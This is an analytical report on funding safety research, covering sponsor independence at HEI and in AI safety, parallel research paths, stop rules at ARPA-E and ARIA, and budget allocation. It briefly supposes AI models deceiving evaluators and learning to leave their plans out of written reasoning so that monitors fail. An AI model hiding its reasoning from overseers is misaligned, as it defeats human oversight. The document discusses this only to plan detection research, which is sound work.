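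HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, overseen by a panel of outside experts. The team checked a sample of the computer records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, repeated the published calculations and then analysed the data in many other ways. It found a programming mistake that had cut short the records of some participants. Correcting it raised the estimate from 26 to 28 per cent.

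The report, published in 2000, also found that the extra risk was concentrated among people with less education. In the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was linked to deaths too, which made it harder to blame fine particles alone. A body would have had a reason to play these findings down if it belonged to the EPA, or to play them up if it belonged to the carmakers.

Some critics in Congress were not satisfied, because the data stayed confidential and the reanalysis covered the same people as the original study. The second complaint is fair, since a reanalysis can catch errors in the records and calculations but can't fix a badly chosen group of participants. Environmental campaigners might worry instead that companies gain from every extra year of study. In this case, the EPA had already issued its limits, and lawsuits delayed them.

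HEI has also had to correct its own work. In 2002 researchers on one of its largest projects, a study of daily deaths in 90 American cities, found that standard statistical software had exaggerated their main result. HEI organised a review and published the revised estimate, which was about half the original.

Several of HEI's later findings have been unwelcome to sponsors. A 2010 review found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse, and a 2025 study found that national limits on exhaust had probably reduced harm to newborns, while local measures against congestion had done little. HEI also takes money from the American Petroleum Institute and ExxonMobil, and a recent HEI study found that oil and gas production was the dominant source of air pollution around the sites it measured. These findings are good evidence that sponsors can't suppress results, but weaker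 evidence that they don't influence which questions HEI studies, because nobody can count the studies it never commissioned.

The main risk now is that the government will cut its share. HEI says that it typically receives balanced funding from the EPA and the vehicle industry. The EPA and 19 vehicle and engine makers sponsored its research programme in 2025. HigherGov, which compiles data on federal awards, lists an EPA award towards the institute's 2025–2030 plan, and in November 2026 HEI was still inviting applications for a three-year research award. But in July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its research office, one of HEI's sponsors within the agency. If companies will only match what the government pays, every $1 million that the EPA cuts will cost the institute $2 million. If they pay more to fill the gap, HEI will start to look like an industry laboratory.

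### Company money and computing in AI safety

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million Alignment Project. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence the selection process and only funds more of the proposals that had already passed review. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps to administer the grant. This arrangement is close to HEI's rules on choosing projects.

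The project falls short in other ways. The government says in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that an expert advisory board leads the project. One member, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's own board in 2024, and another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. HEI would keep both off any committee that chose or reviewed studies, even though they are respected researchers and the project needs people who understand the newest models. Letting the funder decide whether researchers may publish freely is also riskier when some funders sell the products under study.

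OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing, while independent researchers should explore theory and new concepts. This division is probably efficient, but if everyone followed it, only the companies would examine the models most likely to be dangerous, except where a body such as AISI got access.

The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on companies far more heavily than HEI does. If OpenAI and Anthropic provide the full £200 million in credits and other support, they will supply two-thirds of the lab's initial resources. If each gave half of that, losing either would remove a third of those resources. Nineteen companies share half of HEI's costs, so losing an average one would remove less than 3 per cent of its funding.

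Credits are also worth less than cash, because a laboratory can spend them only on the donor's models, at the donor's prices. It can't use them to pay a biologist or try a rival's system. Being tied to a donor matters less in vaccine design, because the laboratory can test a vaccine regardless of whose model helped to design it. It would matter a great deal if the laboratory had to report that the donor's model could help someone make a weapon. Leaving such assessments to AISI is therefore a useful protection, although AISI also relies on the same two companies for access.

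Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* reports that local cloud companies will provide it to groups led by Oxford, University College London and Imperial College, mainly for research on the safety of AI agents. The pledge averages $50 million a year, which would keep about 2,100 chips running continuously at the £2 per chip per hour assumed earlier for the 100-researcher institute. That is more than two and a half times as many chips as the institute would use.

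Nvidia has less reason than an AI developer to care whether a particular model fails a test, but it has a strong interest in how many chips the world buys. Some safety proposals, such as the common limit on computing power discussed earlier, would reduce its sales. Universities that want to study those proposals should use other money. They also need a plan for funding the sixth year. LOFT's operators already had a reactor and a trained team when their sponsor withdrew, and it still took ten countries to pay for eight more tests.

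Access to unreleased models is the weakest arrangement. Like the AEC's licensing staff in the 1960s, AISI needs tests on something that other people control. It has its own money and experts, which the licensing staff lacked, but it doesn't have the legal right of access that Congress gave the nuclear regulator in 1974.

That law would be hard to copy, because Congress was ordering government agencies to open government laboratories, while private companies own the leading AI models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found that such differences can be instructive. Britain has little legal power over American companies, but it could refuse to buy AI for public services from any that won't let AISI test their models. The 1974 law is a closer precedent for the United States.

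### Safeguards worth copying

| Safeguard | Case that supports it | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the safety budget away from the technology's promoters | Idaho's safety research recovered once Ray took it from Shaw | A budget for AISI that the government's AI growth taskforce can't touch |
| Keep sponsors off the committees that choose and review studies | HEI's two separate committees | Alignment Project advisers with company ties take no part in funding decisions |
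| Let researchers publish without a sponsor's approval | Haire's edited reports; HEI publishes whatever it finds | The same publishing clause in every grant, whoever pays |
| Spread the cost among many sponsors | HEI's 19 companies; the ten countries that shared LOFT | More donors for the Biosecurity Lab, and cash as well as credits |
| Put access in law or in a contract | The 1974 duty on agencies to open their facilities | Access to models as a condition of government purchases |
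| Keep experts who can check a company's data | The National Research Council's warning of 1986 | Public researchers who run their own tests as well as reading the companies' |
| Protect staff who disagree | Rosen and Haire lost their posts | Legal protection for company and contract staff who report hazards |

Publishing clauses and conflict-of-interest rules cost almost nothing, and AISI could adopt both before its next grant programme. Protecting staff who report hazards matters more in AI than it did in nuclear power. Outsiders obtained the AEC's internal memos through freedom of information law, but that law doesn't cover private companies, so an employee may be their only way to learn of a hazard.

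The evidence behind these safeguards is uneven. The AEC's records show fairly directly what happens without several of them. HEI's survival for 46 years suggests that its rules work, but it works with a mature industry that the government already regulates. Carmakers also had a legal reason to want research that the EPA would accept, which AI companies mostly lack. Donors who give voluntarily can stop when they lose interest or dislike a result.

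HEI's reanalysis may be the easiest part to transfer to AI, because it needed neither public data nor a new law. An AI company often has good reasons to keep the details of its safety tests private, since publishing them could help an attacker or spoil the tests. But it could give the full records in confidence to an outside team it hadn't chosen, which would repeat the analysis and publish its conclusions. The reanalysis of the two air pollution studies took about three years, which is far too slow for AI models that companies replace within months. A standing team with agreements already in place might do it in weeks, starting with the tests the company relied on most when deciding to release a model.

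## Funding several approaches to one problem and dropping the weaker ones

A funder has to decide how many safety methods to pay for before independent checks can show whether they work. Researchers who want to detect deception in an AI model could study its internal workings, read the reasoning it writes out, or test it in situations designed to catch it deceiving. Nobody knows in advance which will work. The funder can back several methods at once, which is faster, or try them one at a time, starting the next only if the last one fails.

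### How many approaches to start

Suppose that each approach has the same chance *p* of working, and that one approach's failure says nothing about the others. The chance that at least one of *n* approaches works is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each approach has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* approaches fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When each has a 20 per cent chance, five approaches have a 67 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and ten have an 89 per cent chance. The tenth adds less than 3 percentage points.

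A funder should therefore keep adding approaches until the next one would cost more than its expected benefit. If each approach has an independent chance *p* of success and *n* are already under way, one more raises the overall chance of success by *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. If a solution is worth £1 billion and each attempt costs £5 million, it is worth funding seven approaches that each have a 50 per cent chance, 17 that have a 20 per cent chance, or 45 that have a 5 per cent chance. A lower chance of success can justify more attempts because the problem is more likely to remain unsolved after the first few. But if the chance is below 0.5 per cent, even the first attempt isn't worth £5 million.

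### Nelson's aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson studied this question at RAND around 1960, when the US Air Force was paying for rival aircraft designs. His best-known example is about a new fighter, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through it again.

Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a 40 per cent chance, needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

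10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90,

and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64 per cent. The air force pays $10 million more at the start but saves more than that later, so the expected cost falls to $88 million and the time to 50.8 months.

A third prototype saves another four months or so but raises the cost. Nelson assumed that the air force would pay $1 million to save a month, which makes three prototypes the best number. If saving a month were worth $5 million, five would be best.

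| Plan | Chance of a good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost plus $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
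| Up to three, one after another | 78% | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

The last row is Scherer's reply to Nelson, who had compared only plans that start every prototype together. If the air force builds one, tests it, and builds another only if the first is poor, it pays for fewer prototypes on average. Three attempts in series cost $80.4 million, less than any parallel plan, but take 65.7 months. Three at once cost $10.4 million more and finish 19 months sooner, so they are the better choice if finishing a month earlier is worth more than about $540,000.

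Scherer also objects to treating the cost of delay as fixed. A late project loses the benefits it would have produced in the meantime, so the greater those benefits, the more approaches a funder should run at once. In safety research, the loss is the harm that an earlier solution would have prevented. If AI accidents cost $50 billion a year, as in the earlier invented example, and a solution would prevent 1 per cent of that cost, each month of delay costs about $42 million. At that cost, the air force in Nelson's example should build eight prototypes.

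The best plan is often to run some trials at the same time and others later. Scherer calculated the most profitable schedule for a search in which each trial costs $1,000, has a 1 per cent chance of success and could bring benefits of $25,000 a year. Running everything in the first year means 108 trials and a 66 per cent chance of success. Spreading the work over two years allows up to 174 trials and an 83 per cent chance, and the second batch is needed only if the first fails. The two-year plan is much more profitable, but a third or fourth year adds little further profit. For a safety funder, this suggests two rounds of several projects each, unless the danger is very close.

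Funding approaches one at a time becomes more attractive if each team can learn from earlier failures, while funding them in parallel becomes more attractive if teams working at the same time can help one another.

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommends running parallel projects when the advance sought is large, the best method is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Much AI safety research meets all three conditions. Ten small teams can test ten ideas for less than it costs an AI company to build one of them into a leading model.

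### Approaches that fail together

The formula assumes that approaches fail independently, and they rarely do. If two approaches each have a chance *p* of working and their results have a correlation *ρ*, the chance that at least one works falls to

1 − (1 − *p*)² − *ρp*(1 − *p*).

A correlation of 0 means that one prototype's result doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 means that the two always succeed or fail together. Two of Nelson's prototypes have a 64 per cent chance of including a good design if they are independent, but only 52 per cent if the correlation is one half. Above a correlation of about 0.17, two prototypes become more expensive than one. If each month of delay is counted as a $1 million cost, the second prototype is still worthwhile up to a correlation of about 0.48.

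Competing teams tend to choose similar approaches. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) analysed two rival teams that each choose a project, with the whole reward going to the winner. Society gains nothing extra if both teams solve the same problem, so it is better for society if they take different approaches. When one team moves to a more unusual method, the other becomes more likely to succeed in cases where the first fails. Society benefits from that, but the first team doesn't, so it stays too close to its rival.

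In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, teams want to differ because a team that wins alone earns more than one that shares the credit. But they don't differ enough, because unusual methods cost more or are less likely to work. Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". The analysis is purely theoretical and covers only two teams, but the incentive seems real, since scientists get most of the credit for being first and referees find it easier to judge a familiar method.

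A single funder isn't a complete solution, because it can have favourite methods of its own. Scherer notes that an organisation running several trials may lean towards one broad technical approach, which reduces the value of the trials. The US cancer virus programme had this problem because it focused heavily on one family of viruses.

A funder can set one goal and support several ways of reaching it. ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, did this in a programme to make cheaper high-voltage electronic switches, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). One team worked with diamond and others with gallium nitride, but all aimed for the same price range.

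A funder can also check whether a single fact could make several projects fail at once. Ten methods for detecting deception might all rely on the reasoning that a model writes out. If models learn to leave their plans out of that text, all ten will fail. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the text remains informative, even a thousand such projects have at most a 50 per cent chance of producing a success. A project that studies the model's internal workings may then be more useful than an eleventh project that reads its text.

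### When to give up on an approach

After two years without a result, a funder can't easily tell whether the method is bad or the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher in this position. Each new approach costs something to start and may be unsound. Only a sound approach can produce a breakthrough, and it eventually will, but it takes longer if the problem is hard.

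Suppose first that everyone knows how hard the problem is. If an approach has a starting chance *ν* of being sound, and sound approaches produce breakthroughs at a rate *λ* a year, then after *K* years without success the chance that it is sound is

*ν*e^(−*λK*) ÷ (*ν*e^(−*λK*) + 1 − *ν*).

Suppose an approach starts with a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If the problem is easy and sound approaches take a year on average to produce a result, the chance falls to 27 per cent after one year without a result and 12 per cent after two. If the problem is hard and they take four years on average, the chance is still 44 per cent after one year and 38 per cent after two. Dropping an approach after two years without a result is therefore reasonable for the easy problem but much too harsh for the hard one.

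When the difficulty is known, Wu finds that the researcher should work on each approach for a fixed time, then move on and never return to it. This time is longer when new approaches are expensive to start, and shorter when sound ones produce results quickly.

When the difficulty of a problem is unknown, the best plan includes returning to earlier approaches. If the second approach also fails, the researcher has more reason to think the problem is hard and less reason to blame the first approach. Each approach therefore deserves more time as more of them fail. In one of Wu's examples, with time measured in years, the researcher spends 1.06 years on the first approach and the same on the second, then divides about seven weeks between them before starting a third.

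Wu also finds that a researcher who depends on an investor tries new approaches too rarely, because the investor takes part of the reward for success. Grant holders probably have a similar problem, since a proposal commits them to a method and changing it may mean applying again.

The model describes one researcher with limited time and equally promising ideas, so a funder can't use it to set exact dates. It does suggest that funders should treat most stops as reversible, by paying teams to store their data, samples and code, and should let grant holders change methods without a new application.

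### Five routes to the atomic bomb

The US atomic bomb project is the most famous case of parallel research. In 1942 the government was backing five ways to get material for a bomb. Three separated uranium-235, the rare form that can sustain an explosion, from ordinary uranium. One of these used centrifuges, one used magnets, and one pushed gas through a porous barrier. The other two made plutonium in reactors, which used either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. In May 1942 officials expected each route to cost about $100 million.

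According to Scherer, the ranking of the five approaches changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 gas diffusion and centrifuges looked best. The centrifuges then proved intractable, and the government cancelled the planned centrifuge plant in November 1942. A manager who had kept only the two favourites of December 1941 would have dropped magnetic separation and plutonium.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives the share of the $1.83 billion programme that went to each plant.

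| Route | Share of spending | Approximate cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas diffusion | 26% | $480 million | Supplied much of the enrichment |
| Magnetic separation | 24% | $440 million | Easiest to get working, but the most expensive for what it produced |
| Graphite reactors for plutonium | 20% | $370 million | Supplied the plutonium bomb |
| Heavy water | 1% | $18 million | Stayed small |
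| Centrifuges | Not listed separately | – | Plant cancelled in 1942 |

The three big plants cost roughly four to five times the original forecast, so the 1942 estimates were a poor basis for choosing a single route.

The routes also competed with each other less than the formula assumes. Late in the war, engineers realised that each separation method worked best at a different stage of enrichment, so they ran the methods in sequence and added a cheap one based on heat. Uranium-235 was very expensive to separate but easy to turn into a bomb, while plutonium was cheaper to make but needed a far more complicated design. The first bombs of the two kinds were ready within three days of each other.

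Two of the routes show the risk of dropping an approach by mistake. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got centrifuges working, and centrifuges became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams could have done the same, because the missing improvements were fairly minor. Those teams had settled on a basic design too quickly and then only adjusted it. In Britain and Germany, physicists measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and discarded it. The Americans told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never found it and had to rely on scarce heavy water from Norway.

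A second team with its own graphite could have caught the error cheaply. Before a funder drops an approach because of one measurement, it should pay someone else to repeat it.

The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how much to spend. People study it because it succeeded, and it cost only about nine days of American war spending. Money was easier to find than scientists, who were also needed for radar and other work. AI safety may also be shorter of researchers than of money. If only 20 people can do a certain kind of research, funding ten approaches may leave two people on each, which could be worse than putting five people on each of four.

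### Six vaccines at once

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get a Covid vaccine within months. It backed six main candidates, two using each of three technologies, and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished. By the end of that summer, its contracts with the six developers were worth about $11 billion.

| Developer | Technology | Early US contracts | Outcome in the United States |
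|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | Messenger RNA | $1.95 billion | Authorised in December 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | $2.5 billion | Authorised in December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Harmless virus as carrier | $1.5 billion | Authorised in February 2021; restricted in 2022 because of rare blood clots |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Harmless virus as carrier | Up to $1.2 billion | Never authorised |
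| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Authorised in July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion | Never authorised |

Vaccines that used the same technology had similar results. The developers of both messenger RNA vaccines reported about 95 per cent effectiveness in November 2020, and both protein vaccines ran late. A government that had put all its money into six protein vaccines would have had as many candidates but waited much longer. Before 2020, no regulator had approved a messenger RNA vaccine for general use, so a cautious panel choosing one technology could easily have picked another.

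The six vaccines still shared some weaknesses. All of them taught the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein, so if that hadn't protected people, all six would probably have failed. One Baltimore factory was making both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, and in 2021 a mix-up there ruined about 15 million doses. Funders tend to check whether their projects rely on the same science but forget that they may also rely on the same suppliers.

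The programme dropped very few vaccine candidates. The government had separately given Merck $38 million for a vaccine that used a live, multiplying virus. Merck ended that work itself in January 2021 after weak results in early trials. The government kept paying for some of the slower candidates after the first two had succeeded, and gave away AstraZeneca doses that it couldn't use at home.

Keeping the slower candidates was partly sensible, because a second vaccine adds supply and protects against a late safety problem like the blood clots. In Nelson's example, by contrast, one finished aircraft is enough. Scherer accounts for the value of extra successes and finds that it makes parallel work more attractive.

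The $11 billion of contracts cost little compared with the harm from Covid. If a life is valued at $10 million, the contracts had to prevent only 1,100 deaths to be worth the money, and in January 2021 Covid was killing about 3,000 Americans a day. Most safety problems have neither such a clear toll nor a test that gives an answer within months, so funders usually have much weaker evidence for deciding which approaches to drop.

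### Ending projects at ARPA-E

Parallel research is much cheaper with a stop rule, a condition fixed in advance for ending a project's funding. For example, a funder that wants to detect deception in AI models might give ten teams £300,000 each for a year, then the best four £1 million each, and finally the best two £3 million each. This would cost £13 million, compared with £43 million for funding all ten teams through every stage.

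In the first year, the funder could require each method to catch at least half of a set of deliberately deceptive models, with false alarms on no more than 1 per cent of honest ones. An independent team should build the set, so that nobody can tune a method to it.

ARPA-E has more experience of stopping projects than most public funders. Congress told it to set milestones and to quickly end or restructure projects that missed them, according to *Insight Issue 2* (2022), a magazine from the cable maker Prysmian. *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, in Physics Today, reports that a manager can end a stalled project at their own discretion.

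Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, used the agency's internal data to study how managers used this power. Staff changed projects frequently, especially the timelines. They responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects whose time or budget was cut were less likely to produce early research outputs than uncut projects of a similar final size.

If a project whose budget was cut has done worse than one that was always small, the managers were probably cutting weak projects, as good managers would, rather than trimming at random. But the cuts could also have disrupted the work and lowered its output. Nobody can see what the projects would have produced with their full budgets, and the outputs measured are short-term.

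Being able to end projects early may also let managers choose riskier ones. Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E's directors tended to choose proposals on which experts disagreed, without a significant loss in short-term performance. The National Academies considered this active style of management important to the agency, but not enough to guarantee success.

Cancelling a project is politically awkward because the money spent on it looks wasted. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Don’t Let Fear of Failure Stifle American Energy Innovation* recommends dividing projects into stages with clear criteria for moving on, and warns that public opinion and congressional oversight affect how much risk an agency will take. If the funder publishes the criteria before the first award, it can explain a cancellation as part of the plan.

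### How ARIA changed course

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives its programme directors similar freedom. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 to build AI that comes with mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" system would let an AI act in, say, a power grid only if it could show that the action met a safety specification.

The programme had one part to build the mathematical tools, another to train AI to use them, and a third to try out the results in real industries. For the industrial part, ARIA funded nine teams in April 2025, including one on business software and one on the electricity grid, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Funding teams in different fields spread the risk that one industry would prove unsuitable.

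For the AI training part, ARIA planned to fund a single organisation with £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's money. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, so teams competed over the plan, but only one would have done the work.

In November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million closed, ARIA cancelled the award. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought the models would soon have many of the abilities the new team was supposed to develop. When he told colleagues that they would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

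The money went to the mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later also dropped a planned second round of industrial projects. It let the first nine run to their scheduled end and considered extending the best. It now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that use AI to prove that software or hardware is secure. Under the current call, ARIA wants new teams to work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. It reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them.

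Nora Ammann became the programme's director in 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she gives a second reason for the change. She thinks countries are less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. So the programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027, now aims to make society's software harder to attack.

Cancelling before the main award cost little, and it seems to have been the right decision, because AI models have since become much better at writing computer-checked proofs. But ARIA doesn't appear to have set a rule in advance for when to stop this part of the programme. The decision depended on a director willing to admit that his plan was out of date and colleagues who encouraged him. A less candid director could have made the award, and nobody outside ARIA would have known that it was unnecessary. ARIA could have announced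 at the start that it would cancel the £18 million award if commercial models reached a given score on a test of proof-writing.

The revised programme also relies more heavily on mathematical proof, since both remaining parts depend on it. A proof is only as good as the specification it checks. Ammann acknowledges that people will have to examine those specifications very carefully, and part of the tools budget pays for ways to help them. If those checks fail, the cybersecurity projects and the tools will both lose much of their value. This is a reasonable risk for one programme, as long as other British funders back methods that don't rely on proof.

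ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) shows the same approach across the agency. ARIA spent £152.3 million of a permitted £183.9 million and says it doesn't try to spend up to the limit, because it expands, changes or stops programmes as evidence comes in. During the year it introduced annual evaluations of programmes and benchmarks for projects. Another programme, on forecasting climate tipping points, is due a second call worth £13.45 million, with the stated aim, in part, "to pivot funding" (ARIA (2026)).

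The underspend is a good sign only if it comes from stopped projects, since slow contracts would also leave money unspent. ARIA could settle the question by publishing how many projects it ended each year and why.

### Stopping too little or too early

If a funder never ends any of its projects, either the projects are very safe or its reviews probably aren't rigorous enough. Suppose a funder backs ten independent projects, each with a 70 per cent chance of deserving to continue at the halfway point. The chance that all ten deserve to continue is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent.

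Extensions can hide a funder's failure to drop weak projects. Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E's managers changed timelines more than anything else, and a manager who dislikes confrontation can keep giving a failing team more time. A funder should therefore track how many months it adds to projects as well as how many projects it ends. A second extension for the same missed milestone should need approval from someone who didn't choose the project.

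Cutting to one approach too early is harder to spot because it looks decisive. One warning sign is that the leading approach changed at either of the last two reviews, as happened repeatedly with the bomb material, since the next review may well change it again. Another is that all the surviving teams trained in the same laboratory or share the same key assumption.

The cost of delaying the choice between methods is often modest. Suppose two methods remain and exactly one will work. Reviewers would pick the right one 70 per cent of the time if they chose now, and 90 per cent of the time after another year of work on both. Keeping the second team for that year would cost £5 million and raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, so it would be worthwhile if a solution is worth more than £25 million.

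## Dividing a budget among many different problems

Once a funder knows how many approaches to back for one problem, it must decide how much money each problem should get. That depends on how the problems combine.

Sometimes each solution is useful on its own. Keeping silver particles out of rivers protects fish even if nobody learns whether factory dust harms workers' lungs. The benefits add up, so the funder wants the set of solutions with the greatest total value.

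In other cases, safety requires solving every problem. A company that wants to keep a dangerous AI model out of the wrong hands must stop thieves from copying it, users from tricking it and staff from leaking it. An attacker needs only one way in, so solving two of the three problems may achieve very little. Most real portfolios fall in between.

### Ten grants and three problems

Suppose a funder has ten equal grants for three equally valuable problems. A single grant has a 50 per cent chance of solving the easy problem, a 20 per cent chance of solving the medium one and a 10 per cent chance of solving the hard one. Assume for now that grants succeed or fail independently, so the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives the chance that at least one of *n* grants solves a problem.

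If the benefits from different problems add together, each grant should go where its marginal return (the extra benefit it brings) is highest. After *n* grants on a problem, the next one raises the chance of solving it by *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*, as before. The table shows these gains in percentage points.

| Grant | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
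| Second | 25.0 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| Third | 12.5 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| Fourth | 6.3 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| Fifth | 3.1 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

Of the ten largest numbers in the table, three are for the easy problem, five for the medium one and two for the hard one. If the funder divides ten grants this way, the problems' chances of being solved are 87.5, 67.2 and 19.0 per cent, so it solves 1.74 of them on average. The medium problem gets the most money because the first few grants to the easy one leave little room to improve its chances. Moving the medium problem's fifth grant to the hard problem would make almost no difference.

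Economists have long known this rule. Adda and Ottaviani, in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, credit Charles Peirce with applying marginal analysis to research budgets in 1879. When problems differ in value or grants differ in price, the funder multiplies each gain by the value of a solution and divides it by the price of the grant. If solving the hard problem were worth three times as much as solving either of the others, the best split would be 2, 2 and 6.

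### When safety requires all three

If safety requires all three solutions, the funder has to multiply the chances instead of adding them. The 3, 5, 2 split then gives

0.875 × 0.672 × 0.190 = 11.2 per cent.

To find a better split, the funder can start with one grant on each problem, since a problem with no grants makes the whole product zero. That gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. A second grant on the hard problem raises its chance from 10 to 19 per cent, which multiplies the overall chance by 1.9. A second grant multiplies it by 1.8 on the medium problem and by 1.5 on the easy one, so the hard problem comes first. Repeating the comparison for each of the remaining grants leads to a split of 2, 4 and 4:

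0.750 × 0.590 × 0.344 = 15.2 per cent.

The hard problem now gets twice as many grants as before, because its low odds hold everything else back.

A funder that isn't sure how the problems combine can choose 3, 4 and 3. That split also gives an average of 1.74 solved problems and a 14.0 per cent chance of solving all three.

### Fixed costs and shared failures

Suppose only an institute can work on the hard problem, and setting it up costs as much as three grants. A funder choosing one grant at a time would never start the institute, because the setup money solves nothing by itself, so the funder has to compare whole plans for spending the budget.

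If the benefits of solving each problem add up, the best plan without the institute puts four grants into the easy problem and six into the medium one, and solves 1.68 problems on average. Setting up the institute leaves money for only seven grants' worth of research, and the best plan that includes the hard problem solves 1.46 on average. The funder should therefore not fund the hard problem unless solving it is worth slightly more than twice as much as solving either of the others.

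If safety requires all three solutions, the funder must pay for the institute. The best split of the remaining money is 2, 2 and 3, and the chance of solving everything falls from 15.2 to 7.3 per cent.

A bigger budget can make the institute worthwhile. With 20 grants and benefits that add up, the funder solves 2.20 problems on average with the institute and 1.94 without it. Small funders who each decide they can't afford an institute may therefore do better by paying for one together.

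The best split also changes when projects are likely to fail together. Suppose every project on the medium problem relies on one assumption that has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each grant has a 40 per cent chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. A single grant still has a 20 per cent chance of success, but each further grant adds less than it would if the projects were independent. The best split becomes 3, 3 and 4 if the benefits add up, and 2, 3 and 5 if safety requires every solution. In both cases, money moves from the medium problem to the hard one.

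The different problems may also be linked, since a general advance, such as AI that speeds up research, might make all three easier to solve. For given odds on each problem, such a link would raise the chance of solving all three without changing the average number solved. If the problems succeed or fail together as far as their odds allow, the chance of solving all three equals the chance of solving the least likely one. The 2, 4, 4 split would then have a 34 per cent chance instead of 15, and the best split would be 1, 3 and 6, with a 47 per cent chance.

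### The odds are guesses

Nobody knows whether a grant on detecting deception has a 20 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of success, and the expert surveys discussed earlier are too small to settle the question. A calculation built on such guesses may not be worth doing.

One way to find out is to halve the odds and see how far the answer moves.

| Odds per grant (easy, medium, hard) | Best split if benefits add up | Average solved | Best split if safety requires all three | Chance of all three |
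|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 10% | 3, 5, 2 | 1.74 | 2, 4, 4 | 15.2% |
| 25%, 10%, 5% | 5, 5, 0 | 1.17 | 3, 3, 4 | 2.9% |
| 50%, 20%, 5% | 4, 6, 0 | 1.68 | 2, 3, 5 | 8.3% |

The best split changes quite a lot, and sometimes gives the hard problem no money. But using the wrong split does much less harm than the table might suggest. If the true odds were half of what the funder believed, its 3, 5, 2 split would solve 1.09 problems on average, compared with 1.17 for the best split. If safety required all three solutions, the funder's 2, 4, 4 split would have a 2.8 per cent chance of success, compared with 2.9 per cent for the best split. Even if the hard problem turned out to be impossible, the 3, 5, 2 split would solve 1.55 problems on average, compared with 1.68 for the best split.

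Bad guesses about the odds of success do limited damage to how a budget is divided, at least when the problems are about equally valuable. They matter far more for how large the budget should be. A programme with a 15 per cent chance of making a technology safe may justify 10 grants, while one with a 3 per cent chance may need 40 grants or a different plan.

The last row of the table also helps explain some arguments about priorities. When the hard problem starts to look harder, the best response is to drop it if the benefits of solving each problem add up, but to spend more on it if safety requires solving every problem. Two experts could therefore agree that a problem is nearly hopeless but disagree about whether to fund it more, because they have different views of what happens if it stays unsolved.

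### Rules that funders use

Few public funders calculate marginal returns. They tend to use simpler rules, and the example gives a rough idea of what each one costs.

| Rule | Split (easy, medium, hard) | Average solved | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal return, benefits add up | 3, 5, 2 | 1.74 | 11.2% |
| Marginal return, safety requires all three | 2, 4, 4 | 1.68 | 15.2% |
| Equal shares | 3⅓ each | 1.72 | 14.0% |
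| Shares in proportion to a score for the odds | 6, 3, 1 | 1.57 | 4.8% |
| Shares by applications, easy problem most popular | 5, 3, 2 | 1.65 | 9.0% |
| Shares by applications, hard problem most popular | 2, 3, 5 | 1.65 | 15.0% |
| Fixed political shares that favour the easy problem | 8, 1, 1 | 1.30 | 2.0% |

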